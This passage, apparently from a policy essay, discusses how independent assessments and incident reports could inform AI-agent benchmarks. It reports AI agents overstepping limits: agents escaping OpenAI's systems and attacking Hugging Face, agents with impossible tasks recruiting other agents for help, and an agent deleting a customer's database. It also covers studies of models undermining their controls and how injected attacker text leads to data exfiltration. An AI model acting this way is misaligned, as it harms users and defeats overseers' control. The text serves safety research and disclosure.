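METR could publish the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to describe which important evidence it couldn't discuss. The assessment covered the speed of AI research, so Anthropic might treat logs of a database deletion differently. Even so, a benchmark author can't build a scenario from a conclusion whose evidence is missing.

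OpenAI's first agreements, in November, are narrower. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls. The staff may publicly explain the limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests.

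OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the program as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but also said the agreements fell short of the promise.

Neither pilot would normally cover a customer's deleted database. Even an accidental deletion inside OpenAI might not be covered, because Apollo is looking for subversion. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends a more useful scope for this purpose, which includes how companies monitor their internal agents and what permissions those agents have, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

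The attack on Hugging Face shows how much outsiders can add when they see the records. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the attack and found, among other things, that OpenAI had missed several chances to notice the agents' activity, going back to late May (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). Jackson and Ford were also alarmed by the limits of the investigation.

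METR had learned from the agents' messages and transcripts that the trouble began when agents with an impossible task found a way to contact others and asked for help. Wang and colleagues used this account to recreate that first step with 70 agents, half of which couldn't finish because they lacked a key. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests on it. When the file listed a read-only copy of some data instead, none of the 70 agents posted.

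The researchers would not have got the idea for this experiment from a headline about AI agents hacking a company. The later escape was harder to study because it depended on flaws in OpenAI's systems, which the researchers could not rebuild offline.

### Reasons to withhold details

Reports may withhold details because someone might copy an attack. Kumar and colleagues publish only short excerpts from their sources and no new attack code, because a convenient catalog could make existing exploits easier to find. Withholding details is sensible while a flaw is unfixed. Once it is fixed, a benchmark author mainly needs to know where the attacker's text entered, what the agent could do and how the data got out. The attack's exact wording matters less because current models resist many of the published attacks.

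Most of ROGUE-AI's harmful incidents are accidents. Publishing details of an accident raises much less concern about copying, because the report contains no attack method for a criminal to repeat. Revealing a company's loose permissions could still invite an attack, but the company can fix them before publication.

Privacy concerns limit reports of accidents as much as reports of attacks. An agent's log may contain a user's messages, browsing history and account details, and confidentiality agreements can prevent a company from sharing or even keeping the log. Agarwal and Nene warn that fear of privacy breaches may discourage people from reporting incidents. Redaction can solve much of this problem for a benchmark author, who needs to know that a query returned no rows but doesn't need the names in SaaStr's database. Redaction is harder when private details in a long conversation explain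 the user's request.

Liability is a harder problem. Ezell and colleagues point out that companies are unsure what legal risks they take by documenting and sharing incidents. Redaction doesn't help much, because the scenario may depend on the same fact that makes a company look careless, such as testing on its live database. A rule like aviation's, which gives limited immunity to those who report promptly, could make AI companies less afraid of regulators, but it wouldn't stop a customer from suing.

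Companies could release more without waiting for such a rule. Once a vendor has admitted that its agent deleted a customer's database, as Replit did, the most damaging fact is already public. Adding the model version, the order of the commands and a redacted copy of the last query result would expose little else, and scenario writers would have fewer details to guess.
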